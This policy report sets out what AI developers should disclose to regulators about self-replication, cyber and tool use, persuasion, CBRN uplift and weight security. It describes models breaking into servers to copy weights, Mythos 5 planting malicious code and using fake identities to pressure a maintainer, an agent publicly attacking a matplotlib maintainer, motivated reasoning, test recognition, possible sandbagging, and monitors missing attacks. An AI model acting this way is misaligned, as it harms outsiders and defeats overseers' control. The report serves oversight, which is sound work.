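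California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, but does not require a threshold for self-replication. Once a company removes such a threshold and publishes its reasons, its framework no longer obliges it to test whether its models can copy themselves.

### What a useful report would contain

Many people doubt that scores on component tasks say much about real replication, and Palisade's results partly bear them out. Claude Opus 4.5 broke into the server in all 37 runs that it did not refuse. Averaged over the study's eight milestones, its success rate was 84%, yet only 16% of those runs ended with a working copy. The same thing happens when each step is merely fairly reliable. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four independent steps completes all four in one go only 13% of the time:

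0.6^4 ≈ 0.13.

The whole-task score can mislead too, because it can hide how close a model is to succeeding. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored only 16%, but it copied the weights to the target in 32 of 37 runs and mostly failed at the last step, getting the copy to answer. Opus 4, six months earlier, had copied the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Three months after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 got past the last step as well and scored 81%. Component scores had shown which obstacle remained, which a regulator needs to know for an early warning. A good report would therefore give both kinds of score.

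The table drafts the contents of such a report, using Palisade's test of Opus 4.6 as the example.

| Item | What the developer should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model had to do, and what the testers did for it | Break into a server with one easy flaw and install a model; the testers supplied the address |
| What it copied | Its own weights or another model's | Another model's, about 119 gigabytes |
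| Success rate | Completed runs, total runs and results for each step | 29 of 36 runs, after excluding 4 refusals; all but one of the 36 transferred the weights |
| Tools | What the model could use, and who approved its actions | A command line, with automatic approval of every command |
| Effort | Prompts, scaffolding and training tried to bring out the ability | Seven ways of wording the task; general-purpose scaffolding; no special training |
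| Safeguards | Which protections were on, and how often they stopped the model | The model's own refusals, in 4 of 40 runs |
| Not tested | Steps of real replication that the test left out | Finding targets, earning money, evading defenders |

Developers should report results both including and excluding the runs a model refused. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of all its runs and 33% of those it did not refuse. The 15% figure describes how the model behaves for customers, but the 33% figure is a better guide to what someone who stole the weights could do, because further training can remove refusals. Refusals can also be avoided without the weights, as Palisade did with the Qwen models by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation.

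The effort entry is the easiest to leave vague, and a low score means little without it. Nolan reports that small models in Anthropic's experiments did much better at the setup task when earlier copies had written notes for them. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and later ones up to 84%. A developer that never tried using notes could have reported the lower number in good faith. The number could also be low because the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed, which even extensive extra prompting might not correct.

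## Reporting on models that act: cyberattacks, tool use and influence on people

The vaguest of the four test topics in President Biden's 2023 order was "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". The phrase could mean at least three things: operating software and machines of any kind, attacking computers, or swaying people, for instance by running fake accounts before an election.

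The text best supports the broadest reading, tool use in general. Biden listed discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits as a separate topic, so a reading limited to cyberattacks would make this topic largely redundant, although finding a flaw isn't the same as using it. A reading limited to persuasion fits even less well, because the phrase concerns influencing events with tools and doesn't mention opinions or beliefs, though an election is an event. The definition of a covered model in the Federal Register also counts against that reading, since its examples of serious risk include offensive cyber operations and evading human control but not persuasion. On the broad reading, a cyberattack counts because the model carries it out with software. Persuasion counts if the model uses a tool for it, such as a set of social media accounts, and probably doesn't if the model only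 argues with a user in a chat.

A company trying to comply would have had to guess which tests to report. Suppose it had run 200 tests of models using tools, of which 180 measured ordinary work such as repairing code, 15 measured attacks on computers and five measured persuasion. The text gave some support for reporting all 200, only the 15 or only the five. Reporting all 200 could have taken much of the eight weeks of staff time expected for a year's reports. If the company had reported only the 15, the department might have called its answers incomplete and given it 14 days to correct them. The government would have lost more than the companies, because it could not have compared firms that read the phrase differently. The department could have solved this by sending precise questions, but it never finalized the rule.

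### How current laws treat each kind of action

In California, New York and Illinois, ordinary tool use does not by itself count towards a catastrophic risk, but a cyberattack or a listed crime such as theft can count if it takes place without meaningful human oversight. California's law does not define "meaningful", so developers have to decide what it covers when they assess the risk. Suppose someone starts an agent in the evening, it carries out an attack during the night, and the person reads its logs the next morning. The attack seems to lack meaningful oversight, since the person had no chance to stop it, although a developer could argue that reading the logs is enough.

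These laws cover persuasion only when it is part of a listed crime, such as extortion. California's wording includes theft by false pretences, so it would probably cover a model that tricked people out of $1 billion in one incident. The laws would not cover a model that swung an election by lying to voters, because it would not have killed, injured or stolen from anyone.

California's legislators did not discuss persuasion in the findings of SB 53, so any explanation for the omission is an inference. One reason is probably that they defined catastrophe by deaths and property damage, which does not cover influence on how people vote. Another likely reason is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation.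 Requiring AI developers to report on a model's ability to mislead voters would have invited a similar lawsuit.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice covers cyber offence, and also manipulation when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The chapter also comes closest to the broad reading of the 2023 phrase, because the sources of risk that signatories must consider include a model's access to tools and physical systems and the degree of human oversight.

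### Tests of hacking ability

Evaluators usually measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Longer tests require a series of steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, outperformed earlier ones, especially on attacks with many steps. The following month, AISI reported that a Mythos model was the first to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The model also completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts, though ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate.

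These tests measure a model's capability, so they do not show whether it will attack something without permission. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release to date but warned that the model's skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions.

### The July 2026 test

Three months later, a newer model used ordinary internet services to try to plant malicious code and pressure a real person into accepting it. This fits all three readings of the 2023 phrase. AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and six other models could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

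In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

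AISI accepted part of the blame because some of the instructions wrongly put the intended solution off limits. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model attacked the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But bad instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

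During the attack, the model described the maintainer in its written reasoning as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary before letting the model continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs, yet about four were enough for it to mostly answer, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs.

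Anthropic got a much bigger change by intervening earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. These results are consistent with AISI's, because AISI made its edits just before the model submitted the malicious code. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a warning about harm prevents most attacks, or that it makes almost no difference, depending on when it gave the warning.

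The model often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It commonly cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep, and sometimes cited the system clock, which showed 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training process needed to confirm this.

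To see how common the behaviour is, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
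| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might well attack an easier target.

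The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer models did this much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack a real target, because in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results. An attack rate is of little use to a regulator unless the developer also reports how often the model recognised the test and why it held back.

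### Measuring influence on people

One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about how persuasive models are. In much larger experiments published in 2025, AISI and academic partners had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Both gains were larger than the gain from tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

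Such experiments measure changes in volunteers' stated opinions after a conversation. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model could swing a real election, so developers reporting on manipulation have to extrapolate from opinions to votes. Developers disagree about whether their safety frameworks should cover this risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Both still have to assess the risk for the EU because they signed the Code's safety chapter.

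Pressure on a single person is easier to observe, but the Code's definition may not cover it. Anthropic (2026) describes a case that did not occur in a test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack to force the maintainer to reconsider. The Code's definition refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and a volunteer programmer is not usually a high-stakes decision-maker. The July attack might count as cyber offence, because the pressure was meant to get malicious code accepted, but the matplotlib case does not fit neatly under any of the Code's four risks.

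### Limits on action as reportable items

A developer can also report what it allows a model to do. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, but the law does not specify how to describe that oversight. A phrase such as "appropriate human supervision" is too vague for an outsider to check. The table contains more precise draft statements for four common limits.

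| Limit | What the developer should state | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Every tool and login the agent has, and what it can change with each | Compare the list with the system's settings and a sample of logs |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person, and how often reviewers refuse | Submit requests that reviewers ought to refuse |
| Network limits | Which addresses the agent can reach | Try to reach other addresses from inside the system |
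| Monitoring | Share of activity covered, time until a person sees an alert, and detection rate | Plant known bad behaviour and count the alerts |

Network limits are the easiest to check, though a check only shows how the system was set up that day. Written assurances are much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company could have reported in good faith, but wrongly, that these tests ran offline.

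Readers learn little about what an agent can do from a list of permitted tools that includes a web browser or a command line, because either one allows thousands of different actions. In July, for example, Mythos 5 used the internet access that AISI had given it and did not break out of the test system.

Human approval is harder to assess because a log can show that a person clicked "approve" but not whether they understood the request. A reviewer who approves 500 commands an hour is probably not reading them. The refusal rate and the planted requests help show whether reviewers are checking what they approve. In the July test, the person targeted by the malicious code blocked it, and no AISI employee had to approve the agent's actions in advance.

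Response times can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured from the first unauthorised action or from its discovery. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July and the alert came on the 28th. A report that gave only the one-hour figure would have been accurate but misleading. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in the year's incidents was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

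Even a monitor that covers everything can miss an attack if it relies on the model's own account. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The planted examples should therefore include harmful actions that come with an innocent explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already has sections on how the company evaluates its monitors, isolates models and reviews their code, so reporting at this level of detail is feasible.

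Developers also limit agents by telling them what not to do. An outsider can easily confirm that such an instruction exists, but Mythos 5 attacked in 12% of the runs in which its summary contained an instruction not to. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. Developers should therefore list written instructions separately from technical barriers and report how often the model disobeys the instructions.

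## Reporting safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Developers can test a model's ability to hack or self-replicate by having it try. With CBRN weapons, the main worry is that a model helps a person, who must still find materials and do the physical work. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so developers infer uplift from indirect evidence.

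Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to collect. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test compares models with human experts at troubleshooting laboratory methods (*BioTIER*, 2026). A high score doesn't show that a novice could get the same help or use it in a laboratory. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. In a controlled trial, researchers give one group of novices access to a model and compare what they achieve with what a group without access achieves. The developer must then judge what these results imply about real attackers, who may be more skilled and patient than the volunteers, or have far worse equipment.

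### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised laboratory trial so far. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

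Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest hint of uplift was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

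These results do not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, but so few people in either group succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to show that novices failed partly because they used the wrong materials or method. Many people had taken the result as proof that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before assembling DNA. According to the original scoring, 56 people in the model group chose the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%)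 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that many had ordered extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Those 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right materials and method. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

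Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

Uplift looks much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of biology problems, with ten participants from non-science backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A developer could therefore accurately cite one 2026 study for a fourfold uplift and another for no significant uplift.

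Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of how much risk Beam would add to what was already available. Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, some with a pre-launch version of Beam and others with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total uplift over the internet alone keeps growing.

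### Where current models stand

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

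OpenAI's "High" threshold resembles CB-1 because it covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5 in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. A company can therefore place a model above a threshold because it cannot rule out the danger, so the label alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

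The evidence about new weapons is mostly expert opinion. In November 2026 Anthropic published an exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have met it.

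OpenAI has a similar gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory for what would have been weeks of work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no threshold yet for deciding whether a result was worrying.

Companies can also raise a threshold, and someone who reads only their verdicts would not know that they had. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its threshold for new weapons from a model that could "significantly help" an attacker to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic accepted that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers, but judged them to be below the new threshold.

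Outside researchers have proposed firmer criteria. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) would require material uplift in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. It would also measure how often users succeed, so that one lucky participant would not decide the result.

### One model under different legal wordings

Suppose a model gathers information from 40 published papers, discards the errors and arranges the rest into a biological weapons plan that a novice could follow. The plan itself has never been published, although all the information in it is public. Lawmakers have described dangerous help in different ways, and how the model is treated depends on their wording.

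| Text | Help it covers | The model that assembles public facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, test results | Lowering the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors" | Covered, if the company had tested for it |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Probably covered, but the developer has two arguments against it |
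| Federal FRONTIER bill | Assisting in the creation of weapons, in a published summary | Depends on how the bill treats public information |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN attacks and accidents | Covered, if the plan makes either more likely |

The order's clause on test results, published in the Federal Register, concerns how much easier a model makes the task, so it makes no difference whether the facts are already public. The clause refers to non-state actors, which includes a trained virologist in a terrorist group but not a beginner in a government weapons programme. The order's definition of a covered model refers instead to "non-experts", which would include the beginner but not the virologist.

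Under the state laws, a developer could argue that its model's help was not expert-level. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a basic skill that any biology student might teach them. Such help could make an attack possible without being expert-level. The developer could also invoke the exception for information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. That argument is weaker, because a finished plan presents information in a very different form from 40 separate papers. A trial with an internet-only group provides direct evidence on this point. Both groups can reach the same public facts, so any advantage for the model group comes from how the model selects and explains them.

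The legislation-tracking service BillTrack50 summarises the FRONTIER bill's definition as covering a model that assists "in the creation of weapons". If Congress counted only assistance that is not publicly available, the outcome would depend on whether "assistance" means just the facts, which are public, or also the sorting and explaining of them, which are not. Another Senate text from 2026, published by GovInfo, avoids this problem because its test is whether AI could "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a weapon.

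The EU Code includes accidents, so it could also cover a hobbyist who follows the model's plan out of curiosity and releases a pathogen by mistake. The state laws require a weapon, and a careless experiment probably does not count as one.

### The lower threshold for biological models

The 2023 order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. These models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a briefing from a Georgetown University research centre, researchers use them to predict how molecules behave and to design new ones, but an attacker might use them to design a pathogen or toxin, or to alter a dangerous sequence so that screening misses it.

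Such models need far less computation than a leading chatbot. On the European Commission's figures for Nvidia H100 chips at half of peak speed, 10^23 operations take about 57,000 chip-hours. A university with 100 chips could finish in 24 days:

57,000 ÷ 100 = 570 hours ≈ 24 days.

The threshold would therefore have applied to academic groups that had never dealt with a security agency. The order also did not define "primarily", so a model trained with 10^24 operations on 40% biological data and 60% ordinary text would arguably have met neither threshold.

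This threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order, and neither the EU nor the three states adopted a replacement. Models that handle only proteins are unlikely to count as general-purpose in the EU, and few would come near 10^26 operations. Frontier reports therefore mostly cover models that explain biology to people, while specialised design tools go unreported unless a large developer connects one to its own model.

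### Safeguards and their failure rates

Developers usually protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers, and vet users of the least restricted version. They then pay people to attack these defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a layered defence against cyber abuse, made up of refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse.

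Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict biology safeguards, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser ones. When a classifier detects a prohibited biology request to Fable 5, it sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. In August it narrowed the classifiers, and about 85% fewer requests were diverted as a result, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

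That 85% measures convenience for honest users, as does the figure in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards on all topics triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A regulator needs to know the failure rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and how the testers measured it. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers bypassed the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Such a rate means little without a definition of success, because an answer from a school textbook is a much less serious failure than a working protocol.

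Even a low rate can be bad news if attackers can keep trying. By the same calculation as for RepliBench's pass@10 scores, a 2% chance per attempt grows over 50 independent attempts to

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Account checks therefore matter as much as the classifier until the attacker opens another account. The calculation also no longer holds if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly every request. A report should give both the rate for ordinary attempts and the result of a sustained search for such a trick. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, the public version.

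A classifier also protects only the traffic it is applied to. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for everyone on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that hired the contractors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that had no known testing purpose. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, the company had rated the risk from its models "very low". It later corrected this to "low". An accurate failure rate for the classifiers would not have revealed the problem, so developers should also report the share of all use that each safeguard covers,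 including internal and contractor use.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. The classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, and whoever downloads the model can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model, but Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that people can easily train them away, and that modifying a model can cost a few hundred dollars. This is why safeguards did not affect which models the 2023 order covered.

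A useful report on such a model would therefore give test results from after testers removed the model's refusals, and explain whether the developer kept hazardous material out of the training data. Leaving that material out gives more lasting protection, though an attacker may be able to put some of it back with further training.

### What to publish and what to send to governments

A detailed report on weapons tests could help an attacker. A list of the questions on which a model beat the experts would show which questions are most useful to ask, and a description of a successful jailbreak would give away the method. OpenAI, for example, asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new threats using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the usual safeguards. Turner reports that OpenAI kept their findings within the testing group and published only their overall verdict, that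 the model "shows weakness" at thinking up biological threats. Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks.

Many developers would therefore prefer to publish thresholds and conclusions and give the details to a government. Officials with security clearances could then see the dangerous material without it becoming public. But the government would hold the most hazardous findings of several companies in one place and would have to guard them well.

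The main objection to secrecy is that it can hide weak evidence as well as dangerous information. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, for example, outside researchers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but found that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They estimated that on one automated task the human comparison group had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have understated its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusion, though it had done so for other risks.

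Developers could address all of those criticisms without disclosing dangerous details. The number of experts, the hours they spent and the size of the comparison group reveal nothing about how to make a weapon, so developers have little reason to withhold them. The table is a draft division between details that are safe to publish and those that are not.

| Subject | Public report | Government only |
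|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Exact wording, past changes and the result that would cross it | Attack scenarios behind it |
| Trials | Number and background of participants, comparison group, model version, success rates and their uncertainty | Task instructions and transcripts |
| Expert red-teaming | Number of experts, hours, overall verdict and any disagreement | Prompts, answers and specific findings |
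| Safeguards | Share of use covered, failure rate and what counted as failure | Working jailbreaks and topics that the classifiers miss |

If a model helps far more with one stage of weapons work than with the others, naming that stage would show attackers where to focus, but reporting only an average could make the model look safer than it is. For such cases, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 proposed that an independent assessor see all the confidential data, question the company and publish its own conclusion.

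## Reporting how model weights are protected

A thief who has a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of building a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, not counting data and expertise. A thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power costing less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

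Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, because the thief can make more copies. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

Criminals might steal weights to sell them or to extort money from the developer, and states might want them for their armed forces or their own AI companies. Employees may already have the access that outsiders lack, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A model could also copy its own weights out of its developer's network, especially if it writes code there. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice therefore counts AI models, as well as people, as possible insiders.

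### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security in levels, according to which of five classes of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, uses the same five classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | Example of a measure added |
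|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with less money but existing access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
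| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because weights are enormous and text is small. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, a thief needs

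2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days,

which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of ordinary answers every second. RAND's experts nevertheless argued over this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and very disruptive for legitimate users.

The levels provide less protection than they seem to. RAND defines SL4 as security that can "likely thwart" most standard state operations, and the top states can each run more than 100 of those a year. If a developer's defences stop nine attempts in ten, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed (1 − 0.9^10). In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the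 top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

AI has also made the attackers' budgets out of date. RAND treated a large stock of unknown software flaws as something that distinguishes states from other attackers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos has since found thousands of such flaws and written working exploits for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. At $50 a run, an SL2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 200 runs. The attacker would still need a model that doesn't block such requests, and developers can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws first. But a company that measured its security against the attackers RAND described in 2024 should at least say when it did so.

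### What an attestation proves

A company that claims to have reached SL3 is giving its own judgement, because RAND did not write its levels as a certification standard. The weight the claim deserves depends on the attestation behind it, which is a formal statement, by the developer or an outsider, that something such as a security measure is in place. The table ranks the main forms of attestation from weakest to strongest as evidence.

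| Form | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a public document | The company made the claim | Whether the claim is true and how widely the measure applies |
| A statement signed by an officer | A named person takes responsibility for the claim | Whether anybody outside the company checked it |
| A certificate against a general standard | An outside auditor checked a defined set of practices | Whether those practices would stop a skilled thief who wants the weights |
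| An assessment against a named attacker | How far a team with stated skills, time and money got | What a stronger attacker could do, and what has changed since |

This ranking is by strength of evidence, which can differ from legal force. In California, for example, a statement in a published safety framework is weak evidence but legally binds the company that wrote it.

The two best-known general standards are ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a working system for identifying and managing its security risks. SOC 2 is an auditor's report, not a certificate. It covers a company's controls either on one date (Type I) or over a period of months (Type II), so a Type II report is better evidence that staff follow the rules. In both cases the company chooses which systems the auditor examines, so an AI developer could hold both for the systems that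 store customer data but leave out its training cluster.

Meeting a stricter government standard is similarly not enough to put a developer at one of RAND's security levels, because RAND lists each standard as one item among dozens. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which the US government applies to contractors that hold sensitive information. The SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High, a demanding standard for cloud services that hold government data.

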